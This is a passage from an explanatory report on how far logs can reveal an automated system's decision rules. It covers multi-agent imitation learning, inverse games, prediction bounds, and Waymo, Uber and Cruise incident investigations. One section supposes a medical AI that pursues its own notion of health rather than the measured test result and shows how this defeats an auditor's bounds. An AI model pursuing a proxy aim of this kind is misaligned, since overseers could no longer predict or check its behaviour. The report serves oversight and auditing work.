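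In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is large. Suppose two systems each cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. Over 100 rounds, they cooperate throughout and earn 300 each. A copy of the pair that always cooperates also earns 300 each, so the value gap is zero. Against the original, a deviating player does best by defecting only in the last round, when no punishment can follow, and gains 2. Against the copy, the player can defect in all 100 rounds and gain 200. The regret gap is therefore 198, and with 200 rounds it would be 398.

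Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

Jᵢ(new, φ) − Jᵢ(new) = [Jᵢ(new, φ) − Jᵢ(old, φ)] + [Jᵢ(old, φ) − Jᵢ(old)] + [Jᵢ(old) − Jᵢ(new)]

For a player who always defects, this is 200 = 396 − 196 + 0. Comparing the copy with the log can check only the final zero. The 396 depends on what the original would have done after a defection, which the log doesn't record.

The regret gap between the copy and the original can provably grow in proportion to the number of steps H, even if the copy exactly matches the frequency of every situation and action in the log. In the example that proves this, two players share the same reward and have three actions each. The original recommends a₁ to both at the start, which leads to a path with no rewards. If player 1 plays a₂ instead, the players reach a state that never appears in the log. The original would recommend a₃ to both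 there, while the copy has no example to learn from and recommends a₁. Under the copy, player 1 can then play a₂ again and open a path worth 1 per step. Under the original, neither player can open that path alone, so regret is zero for the original and H − 2 for the copy. This deviation benefits both players because they share the reward. Regret measures only how much a player can gain by deviating, so an auditor has to check separately whether the deviation would do harm.

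The other agents cause the problem. Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap equals the value gap for a system acting alone in a fixed environment. The best deviation there is the optimal policy, which achieves the same value whether it replaces the copy or the original, so that value cancels out of the regret gap.

Suppose an auditor fits a model to a car's log and checks that the model has the right number of near-misses in the logged traffic. This checks something like the value gap. Whether drivers could take advantage of the real car by cutting in depends on how it responds to being cut off, and if nobody in the log tried it, the model's response is a guess. Training the model in a simulator doesn't help, because the simulator contains no information about how the real car would have responded.

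### What coverage and queries add

Tang and colleagues show two ways to control the regret gap. The first requires coverage. If the original visits every state with at least some probability β, even ordinary cloning has a guarantee, and the regret gap is at most a constant times

εuH / β

Here ε is the copy's average error over the logged states, and u is the largest loss that a single deviating step can cause. The weakness is the division by β, since 1/β can grow exponentially with the length of the interaction. If a partner defects by mistake in 1 percent of rounds, independently each time, three defections in a row begin in about one round in a million. A copy with an average error of one in a million could therefore be wrong every time in that situation.

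Their algorithm MALICE removes β from the guarantee by reweighting the log. It weights each state by its frequency under a deviation divided by its frequency in the log, and trains the copy to minimize the weighted error under the deviation where that error is largest. A state that makes up 0.1 percent of the log but half of the states visited under some deviation gets a weight of 500. The guarantee becomes εuH, but ε is now the reweighted error, and keeping it small requires enough examples of the rare states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) points out that the analysis of MALICE gives no formal guarantee about how much data is needed.

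BLADES, the other algorithm, doesn't need coverage, but it assumes that the original can be queried for its action in any state. BLADES runs each deviation against the current copy, queries the original in every state this reaches, and retrains the copy on the results. It has the same guarantee as MALICE. An auditor could do something similar if the developer agreed to run the software on situations the auditor chose. For the three rules at the start of this section, it would be enough to test what the system does after a defection and what it does once the partner has gone back to cooperating.

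Tang and colleagues present both algorithms in idealised form and leave practical versions to future work. As written, each algorithm considers every possible deviation. With only ten states and two actions, one player has 2²⁰ deviations, or about a million.

Later work suggests that cleverer analysis of logs cannot remove the coverage requirement. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that a learner with only logs needs a coverage condition even if it knows exactly how actions change the state. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) finds that unless the log covers every state, even a copy that matches the recorded behaviour perfectly does not limit what players could gain by deviating. It also derives a bound for cloned policies from a condition related to dominance, where one strategy beats the alternatives whatever the other players do.

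### Can the system's aims fill the gap?

Auditors who know what a system is trying to achieve may still be unable to work out what it would do in a situation it has never met. Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma care only about their own earnings, and care enough about future rounds. Two players who both use tit for tat are then in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching rules alone. Two players who never forgive a defection are also in equilibrium, so knowing the payoffs doesn't reveal which rule the system follows.

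Cooperation in the log is one clue to the system's aims. A selfish player who knew that its partner would always cooperate would defect. If a competent system cooperates, it either cares about the partner's earnings or expects the partner to retaliate against defection. The log fits both explanations, but they lead to different predictions if the partner becomes unable to retaliate.

Recovering the payoffs from behaviour is also difficult, because a firm like Liu and Lin's acts on its average payoff across the rival's possible actions. Suppose entering a market earns the firm 6 if the rival stays out and −2 if the rival enters, and the rival enters half the time. The average is 2, so the firm behaves exactly like one that earns 2 from entering whatever the rival does. If the rival starts entering 80 percent of the time, the first firm's average falls to −0.4 while the second's stays at 2,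 and the two firms behave differently.

One change in the rival's behaviour is enough here because the example ignores the future. When today's decision also affects tomorrow's market, more payoffs can hide. Take a market with high or low demand, and a payoff that the firm receives regardless of its own action. The numbers are invented, and the percentages show how often the rival enters:

| Demand | Payoff if rival stays out | Payoff if rival enters | Average, policy A | Average, policy B | Average, policy C |
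|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | −2 | 2 | 0 (50%) | 1 (75%) | 0 (50%) |
| Low | −5 | 5 | 0 (50%) | 1 (60%) | 1 (60%) |

Because the firm gets this payoff whatever it does, the payoff can't make one action better than another today. It can affect the firm's behaviour only by giving the firm a reason to bring about one level of demand rather than the other. Under policy A both levels are worth 0, and under policy B both are worth 1, so neither policy gives the firm such a reason. An observer who has seen only these two policies therefore can't detect the payoff. Under policy C, low demand is worth more, so the payoff begins to affect the firm's choices.

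The same reasoning gives the number of rival policies required. With M market states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, a hidden payoff of this kind has MB unknown values. Each observed policy gives M − 1 equations, because the payoff stays hidden only if its average is equal in all M states. A constant added to every value never affects behaviour, so the observer can ignore it. The number of policies must therefore be at least

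E = ⌈(MB − 1) / (M − 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two states and one rival with two actions give E = 3. With ten states and five rivals who each enter or stay out, B is 32 and E is 36. The number falls to 7 if the observer can assume that the rivals' effects simply add up.

Another kind of payoff stays hidden however much the rival's behaviour varies. Suppose a firm values next period's money at 90 percent of today's. Suppose also that it receives a bonus of 10 in every period with high demand, but pays 9 for any action certain to produce high demand next period and proportionally less for actions with a lower chance of doing so. The charge exactly offsets the expected discounted bonus, so the firm's choices don't change. To detect this payoff, the observer needs data from a market that evolves differently. If an action that used to guarantee high demand now produces it only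 half the time, the firm still pays 9 but expects a discounted bonus of only 4.5. Liu and Lin's smallest case therefore requires two laws for how the market evolves, as well as three rival policies. With several rivals whose effects add up, one law can be enough, although this may take more rival policies.

An observer who has recovered the firm's payoffs can calculate its best response to any rival policy in any specified market, including policies and markets that never occurred. The calculation assumes that the firm plays its best response, that its payoffs are the same in all the environments being compared, and that the observer knows the distribution of the private factors that also influence its choices. The firm's payoffs also don't show how its rivals would react in the new market.

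### When an identifiable payoff can't be measured

The formula counts policies regardless of how different they are. A rival that enters with probability 0.500 in one period, 0.501 in the next and 0.502 after that can satisfy it, but noise would hide the firm's response to such small changes.

Liu and Lin calculate that the data needed for a given precision grows at least as fast as 1/η²ᵈ, where η is the spread of the rivals' policies around a common baseline and d is the largest number of rivals whose actions jointly affect the payoff. If the spread is ten times smaller, the observer needs about 100 times as much data when d is 1, and 10,000 times as much when d is 2. Joint effects require so much more data because the rivals decide independently. A payoff that arises only when two rivals enter together can be detected only if both change their habits, and two changes of 1 percentage point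 multiply to 0.01 percentage points. Observing more ways in which the market can evolve does not remove this limit.

In simulations of 2,000 markets with one rival, the confidence interval for a payoff that depended on the rival widened from 0.30 to 8.77 as the spread fell from 0.4 to 0.02. The interval for a payoff that didn't depend on the rival stayed at about 0.11.

Liu and Lin's airline data on American and Southwest had the same weakness. The data cover 241 routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019. Liu and Lin divided them into six groups by period and distance to obtain six different Southwest policies. The formula requires only three for the 12 market states they used. Even so, only 42 of the 48 dimensions of American's payoffs were identifiable. One of the other six is the constant, which cannot be identified from any data.

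Much of the variation in Southwest's behaviour was also due to chance, since the median combination of group and market state had only eight observations. Correcting for this reduced the measured spread from 1.24 to 0.68. Liu and Lin tried dividing the data in five ways, and only two gave a spread larger than chance would explain. The groups also contained different routes, so some of the remaining spread may come from differences between routes rather than changes in Southwest's policy. Liu and Lin could not reject a model in which Southwest has no effect on American's payoffs, but this does not show that American ignores Southwest, because the data were unlikely to reveal an effect even if there was one.

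To learn a car's aims from its logs, an auditor would likewise need drivers who behave very differently in otherwise similar situations.

### Describing every aim that fits

Many aims can fit the same behaviour, so some researchers describe the whole set of aims that fit. Günther, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) do this in *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear—Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* for several players who jointly control a noisy system. Each player's action is a fixed multiple of the system's state and minimises that player's penalty, which depends on squared errors and squared effort.

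A lane-keeping system that shares the steering with a human shows why the aims remain ambiguous. Let x be the car's distance from the centre of the lane, u the system's steering and v the human's. The system minimises the total over time of

qx² + ru² + sv²

where q is its concern for lane position, r its concern for its own effort and s its concern for the human's effort. If the human always steers with v = −2x, then sv² equals 4sx², and only the sum q + 4s affects the system's behaviour. A system with q = 5 and s = 0 steers exactly like one with q = 1 and s = 1. If the human relaxes and steers with v = −x, the sums become 5 and 2. The system that cares about the human's effort now corrects less than the other one. An auditor with logs of a single human steering style couldn't have predicted which would happen.

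Günther and colleagues prove that ordinary least squares exactly recovers each player's rule if the state has varied in every direction. They then give linear equations that describe every combination of costs under which those rules form an equilibrium. The rules themselves are not uncertain because the model assumes that they are linear. Logs of small deviations from the lane centre therefore determine the response to large ones, even if no large ones were logged. The assumption would be badly wrong for a system that hands control back to the human beyond half a metre.

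Kumar and Reddy (2026), in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games*, add physical constraints that hold at every instant, such as the balance of flows in a power network. An observer who leaves out such a constraint may mistake its effects for a player's preferences. Including it can enlarge the set of compatible aims, so the observer may learn less about the players from the correct model. They also prove that the set is convex, so a weighted average of two compatible aims is also compatible. The set also splits by player, so once the observer knows everyone's rules, learning one player's aims does not narrow down another's.

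Most of these methods assume that the players know each other's aims, even though the observer doesn't. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, give an example where this assumption misleads the observer. A blue car wants to move into a red car's lane. Each misjudges which lane the other is heading for, so both drive too cautiously and neither changes lanes. An observer who assumes that the cars know each other's aims concludes that both want to stay in their lanes, and will mispredict what they do next.

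Khan and colleagues infer each car's aims together with its estimate of the other cars' aims. This can explain the deadlock, but with five cars it raises the number of sets of aims to infer from five to 25, because each car also estimates the aims of the other four. The search can also stop at an explanation that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. If a car would act the same way whatever it assumed about another car, logs of its behaviour cannot reveal that assumption.

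### Ruling out decisions

When a single prediction isn't possible, an auditor may still be able to rule out some decisions. Bellot and colleagues work out when this is possible for a system that pursues a known aim using an internal model of the world. Their main assumption is that the system is grounded in an environment, meaning that its internal model gives the correct probabilities for everything that follows from each decision available there. A system trained by trial and error in that environment might come close to this.

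The observer then considers a change to the environment, such as the second drug that fixed every patient's blood pressure in the medical example. Bellot and colleagues call the system weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under every internal model that fits the earlier behaviour. They call the system strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one.

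Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability. Let Y be the outcome the system wants to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let z be the value that the change imposes and c what the system observes when it decides. For each decision d, write p = P_d(c, z) for how often c and z occurred together in the original environment, and m = E_d[Y | c, z] for the average outcome when they did. The lowest and highest average outcomes that d could have after the change are

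- lowest(d) = m·p / (p + 1 − P_d(z))
- highest(d) = (m·p + 1 − P_d(z)) / (p + 1 − P_d(z))

The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if lowest(d) is greater than highest(d*) for some other decision d.

In words, the cases that already had the value z show how each decision works there. For all other cases, the observer has to allow for anything from complete failure to complete success. In the medical example, the system observes nothing before it decides, so both denominators equal 1. Before the second drug, 40 percent of patients already had the blood pressure that it produces. One treatment worked for half of them, and the other for all of them:

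| | Success among the 40% | Possible success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 50% | 20% to 80% |
| Treatment B | 100% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges overlap, so the observer can't tell which treatment is better. B's success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 below A's to 0.8 above it. The log still narrows the possible difference, which without it could be as large as 1 in either direction.

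A decision is easier to rule out when the imposed value is more common in the log. For example, an auditor might ask what the merging car would do if every human driver sped up. Suppose that, by the car's own measure of success, waiting works in 90 percent of encounters with drivers who speed up, and merging works in 10 percent. In month 1 of the earlier table, 40 percent of drivers sped up. Waiting would then succeed at least 36 percent of the time and merging at most 64 percent, so the car might do either. In month 6, 80 percent of drivers sped up. Waiting would succeed at least 72 percent of the time and merging at most 28 percent, so the auditor can rule out merging. The uncertainty comes from the drivers who used to ease off, because nobody knows how they would respond to a merge if they sped up instead.

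Logs from several environments tighten the bounds, and knowing part of what has changed also helps. Suppose the medical AI moves to a hospital with older patients, where 90 percent have the blood pressure in question but nobody knows why. Bellot and colleagues can guarantee that B's success rate is at most about 0.55 below A's, but they can't guarantee anything about the reverse comparison. If nobody knows how the environment has changed, the auditor can't use the log to rule anything out. Auditors are often in this position when other drivers are adapting to a car.

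A system's behaviour cannot answer some questions about its internal model. One is whether the model predicts that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, which is a common definition of fairness. If people like this one have an average outcome of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model might imply that belonging to the other group would change that average by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour that the decisions are fair or unfair in this sense according to the system's model.

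### What the bounds assume

The observer needs to know the results of every decision, including ones that the system rarely makes. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that the system sometimes tries each decision in each situation, as it might while exploring during training, but a finished product often doesn't. If a car never merges in front of a driver who is speeding up, its log contains no evidence about what would happen if it did, and the auditor can't calculate the bounds for merging.

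The system's internal model may also be slightly wrong. Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example for a model whose probabilities could differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. The worst-case difference grew from 0.4 to 0.55 for B and from 0.8 to 0.88 for A.

A system that only roughly maximises its aim may choose a decision slightly worse than another. The observer can then rule out a decision only if an alternative beats it by some margin λ under every compatible model. To set λ, the observer has to know how large a difference must be to reliably affect the system's choice, which is hard to learn from the same log.

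Auditors are least likely to meet the assumption that the log records what the system is trying to maximise. The medical AI might have learned to pursue its own version of health instead of the test result that its developers measure. If a good test result means a good outcome by the system's standard at least 90 percent of the time, the worst-case differences are 0.64 for B and 0.82 for A. If the observer doesn't know how the test result relates to the system's standard, both differences return to 1, their value before the observer looked at the log.

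## What did investigators of automated-vehicle incidents need beyond the trajectories?

In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly filmed driverless Waymo cars passing buses that had stopped for children. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus that displays its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Some of the cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the signals were still active. The footage was good enough to support a fine, but it did not show why a car that had stopped began to move again.

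According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's bus drivers had reported nothing, and it found the problem only when it reviewed its video after an incident in Atlanta. There, on 22 September, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, with students getting off nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. By 20 November the Austin district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to a letter its lawyers sent to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025).

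### A wrong prediction about the bus

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, its software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The software then made the car proceed while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

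These features existed before the problem, which appeared only with a release that changed how the software predicts what other agents intend to do. The new predictions sometimes implied that the waiting car was an obstruction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds |
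| October | Engineers trace the behaviour to its cause |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to call the fix a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

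The decision rule changed in August, because the same scene could now produce a different action. An auditor who compared only the features for clearing the way in the old and new software might have found them identical. An outside log would not help either, because it could record the bus's position, lights and stop arm perfectly and still omit the software's prediction that the bus driver wanted to move.

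Waymo's engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses with the stop arm out. That phrase suggests that cars had sometimes passed buses before, for other reasons. Education Week (2026) also reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine such violations since May 2025, a period that begins well before the August release. Neither is proof, since the rate may have risen from zero and all nine violations may have come in the autumn.

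The 12 citations are also hard to reconcile with the Austin district's 19 violations. The district's video covers a period starting on 19 August, the first day of school, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. If a car passed a bus before it received the new release, the recalled fault can't be the reason. The seven extra violations may also be cases that Waymo examined but couldn't link to the fault, or ones for which it had no citation when it counted. To distinguish these cases, an investigator would need the date of each violation and the software version on each car.

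Even matching one event across two records can be difficult. Waymo's first known event and the Atlanta incident happened on the same day, but Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA describes one that stopped. Neither document makes clear whether this was the same car.

### The incident of 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate, opened its own investigation in January 2026. It soon had an incident that happened eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. The preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives these events:

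1. A westbound bus stopped in the right lane of a four-lane Austin street just before 8 a.m. to pick up students. Its red lights were strobing and both its stop arms were out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
4. The stopped Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
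5. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right.
6. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

The NTSB doesn't time the question precisely, so steps 3 and 4 may overlap.

In this incident, the car drove on too early because a human agent gave the software a wrong answer to a question about the bus. On video, it looks the same as the fault that Waymo had recalled, in which a car stops for a bus, waits and drives on too early. The agent's answer is a hidden cue of the kind the averaging formula describes, so an auditor with only the bus video could mistake the agents' occasional errors for randomness in the software.

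The trade magazine report *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026) overstates the NTSB's findings in its headline. The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. The agent may have been careless, or may have had a poor image or too little time. The software must also have failed to identify the signals with confidence, since it sent the question to the agent. The magazine also reports that Waymo was testing its cars with the district's buses to learn more about the lighting patterns on stop arms, so the company evidently thought recognising the signals might be part of the problem.

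It also isn't clear how much such answers influence the car's decisions. Waymo's *Advice not control* describes remote assistance as advice that the driving software can use or reject. Senator Markey's office questioned seven operators about remote assistance and reports that every company claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice. The office cites the NTSB's case as a reason for doubt. That case shows that a car can follow a dangerous answer. To learn how often cars reject one, an investigator would need the record of every answer, including the many that led to no incident.

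Remote staff can affect a car's behaviour even before they answer its request. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars may request confirmation at traffic lights that have lost power, and that they wait until someone responds. During a power cut in December 2025, requests rose far above the usual volume and answers took longer. A car stuck at a junction that evening was waiting partly because other Waymo cars had also sent requests, and a recording of that junction wouldn't show this.

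### What each record could reveal

| Record | What an investigator could learn from it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Bus cameras | The car's path, the state of the stop arms, and what other traffic did | What the software detected, predicted or asked |
| Vehicle logs | Detected objects, predicted movements, the planned path and the software version | What the remote agent saw, and why the software made a given prediction |
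| Remote-assistance records | The question, the answer, their timing and the images on the agent's screen | Whether the car would have moved without the answer |
| Engineers' tests and change history | Which change altered the behaviour, and what the car does when one input changes | Whether a test reproduces what happened on the road |

The NTSB describes the buses' stop-arm cameras as capturing vehicles that fail to stop or to remain stopped, so they don't provide a count of the cars that behaved properly. The cameras also affect where incidents are reported. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety specialist Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car.

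NHTSA asked Waymo for nearly everything in the lower three rows of the table. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, requests a rendering of each incident that lines up the video with the car's planned path and its predicted paths for other road users, which would expose a wrong prediction about the bus. The requested items also include all video of any remote assistance, the exact software version, the time of any request for help, and the criteria by which the car or a remote agent decides that it may pass a stopped bus.

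NHTSA also asked for a short explanation of the software's decision in each incident, with extra views of its internal workings where the video did not make the behaviour clear. It asked for every relevant design change since March 2020 and the reason for it. Federal law sets penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to comply, while a school district has no comparable power to obtain a company's logs.

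One item in the letter is the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that number, people can't agree on whether the cars were worse than human drivers. Koopman's rough calculation put Waymo's rate of school-bus violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he was confident that the company was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Both could be right, since a fleet could break the law more often and still hit fewer children. But neither claim comes with the encounter counts an outsider would need to check it.

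Koopman also wanted to know whether the behaviour was new. If it was, the safe miles driven by Waymo's earlier software were poor evidence about the software on the road that autumn. The recall report supports this concern for at least one fault, because the change in the prediction method made existing features act in a new way.

### Did the car copy other drivers?

Four vehicles passed the bus on 12 January before the Waymo car did. The car may have copied them, but the NTSB gave only the order of events, which doesn't establish a cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, went further, reporting for Reuters that the passing vehicles "prompted" the car's question.

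This car was the first to stop and moved only after the agent answered. If it had been copying nearby cars, it should have left with one of the first four vehicles. Copying explains an Austin incident from November 2025 even less well. The district's lawyers describe a Waymo car that drove past a stopped bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, then continued through an intersection where all the other vehicles had stopped.

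Human drivers also pass school buses so often that some will be nearby in many incidents, whether or not they influence the car. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. An auditor who fitted a model to the footage could therefore wrongly infer that the passing traffic influenced the car, just as they could with the bystander who moves whenever the pedestrian does.

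The other drivers may still have had an indirect effect. Traffic flowing past the bus could have made the software less confident that the signals were active, leading it to send the question. It could also have misled the agent, who saw, or could have seen, another vehicle go by before answering. These two problems would need different fixes. Waymo could test for the first by running its software on the recorded scene with the passing vehicles deleted, to see whether it still sends the question. It could test for the second by showing the agent's images to other agents, with and without the traffic.

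The software could also have copied human drivers during training, if it learned from recordings that people sometimes pass stopped buses. The evidence suggests a different cause for the recalled fault. It began with a particular release, and Waymo traced it to the interaction between the new predictions and the features for clearing the way. Nobody has published enough about the later incidents to rule out copying in training.

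On 12 January, the Waymo car may instead have influenced the driver behind it, who followed it past the bus. That driver may have taken the car's departure as a sign that it was safe to go.

### One path, two faults

Two internal causes can produce the same path even when no human is advising the car. In July 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says this happened because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. A car that fails to detect the cones may take the same route as one that detects them but swerves to avoid something else, though the first needs better perception and the second needs to rank hazards better.

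The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. In the resulting recall, Waymo temporarily stopped its cars from using freeways. This protects road workers, but new logs will contain no closed freeway lanes, so nobody can use them to judge whether the underlying rule has improved.

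### Did the school-bus fix work?

In a letter of 20 November, the Austin district's lawyers cited five violations after 5 November, when Waymo had written that software updates were in place. They concluded that the updates were clearly not working as intended. But Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, and the last violation the district filmed was on the 14th, so all five cars could have been running the old software. The district had no way to check which version each car was running, and NHTSA wasn't much better informed. On 24 November, a week after Waymo had updated the last car, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking the company whether a fix existed (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

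Later incidents are harder to explain this way. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. More incidents followed on 12 and 14 January, and on 19 January according to The Verge Today (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March, which the NTSB added to its investigation. If Waymo's dates are correct, none of these cars had the old software. The repair may have been incomplete, or these incidents may have had other causes. The wrong answer from Novi played a part in one of them.

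On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. It will also try to determine what caused them, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026).

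The fix could have reduced violations even though a majority of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose the count covers 9 school weeks before the fix and 36 after it, with the same number of bus encounters each week. If the rate of violations had stayed the same, 80 percent of them would have come after the fix, and a majority still would have if the rate had fallen by 70 percent. If the number of weekly encounters grew, an even larger drop in the rate would be compatible with what NHTSA reported. The finding does establish that violations continued in substantial numbers relative to those before the fix.

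The public can't do this calculation with real figures because the company's own count and the total are marked confidential in the filing, which does list eight citations from the Austin district, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, since the Austin buses have cameras and classes had resumed by autumn. But the period includes the summer holidays, and cars can pass buses without being cited, especially in cities whose buses have no cameras. Citations would also fall if fewer Waymo cars drove near schools at pick-up time, even if their decision rule stayed the same.

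By the end of November 2026, the causes of the later incidents and the adequacy of the fix were still undetermined, and the NTSB had not reported a probable cause. On 30 November, Rivers reported a further recall of all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo was still working on a remedy. As before, the fault was that a car could stop for a human signal and then move off too soon, but this similarity is not enough to establish whether the cause is the same.

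### Tempe, 2018

Internal records had already changed the explanation of a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In video from the car, Herzberg becomes visible in the dark only moments before the impact. After viewing it, the city's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult for a human or a machine to avoid.

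The car's path fitted that account. The car hardly slowed before the impact, and a car whose sensors had missed her would have done the same. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), relied on the software's record of detections and predictions, which showed that the radar had in fact detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 40 mph, a car travels some 100 metres in that time.

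The software then failed to predict her path correctly. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go. As a result, it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along a lane, even though it had tracked her moving across the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

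The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such emergencies, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down. Investigators used streaming records and a camera facing the driver's seat to establish that a television programme was playing on the operator's phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

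The detection record therefore ruled out the first explanation, that nothing could have seen her in time. To decide how to divide responsibility among the software, the company and the operator, the NTSB also needed the cabin video, the phone records and Uber's own procedures.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

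Cruise at first told reporters about the human driver and its own car braking but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the company had shown it video only up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. In the shorter version, someone else causes the crash, and the automated car's rule appears to be to brake and stay put. The next few seconds of video contradict that rule because they show the car moving again.

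Those seconds still didn't show why the car had moved. It might have detected a person underneath and pulled over anyway, or it might not have detected her there. The answer came from a record of how the software had classified the collision. In a recall filed in November 2023, Cruise reported that the software had classified it as a side impact. The software's rule was to move the car out of the traffic lane after a side impact but keep it in place after a frontal one.

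The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. A camera on the car's left side had captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software had neither classified nor tracked them. An auditor with that recording could have concluded that the car "saw" her and drove on. A raw sensor recording contains what was available to the software, but investigators also needed the processed record to learn what the software had used.

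### Cars hit from behind

Most crashes involving automated cars are far less serious, and in many of them a human driver hits the automated car from behind. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining Accident Reports Involving Autonomous Vehicles in California*, studied 26 crashes that companies had reported since 2014 and found that more than half were rear-end collisions. This could be because human drivers are inattentive or because automated cars brake unexpectedly.

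The share of rear-end crashes can't distinguish between these. Suppose human-driven cars are hit from behind 10 times in some number of miles and have 20 other crashes, so a third of their crashes are rear-end. If an automated fleet is also hit from behind 10 times over the same distance but has only 5 other crashes, its share is two-thirds. The share is higher only because the fleet has fewer other crashes. Reporting rules can add to the difference, since companies must report minor contacts that two human drivers might settle between themselves.

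A rate per mile is more useful. If an automated fleet is hit from behind more often than human-driven cars on the same roads at the same times, with the same minor contacts included, then something about the cars or about how people drive near them is probably responsible. But similar rates can hide very different rules. These two fleets are invented:

| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
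| Hard braking events | 200 | 1,000 |
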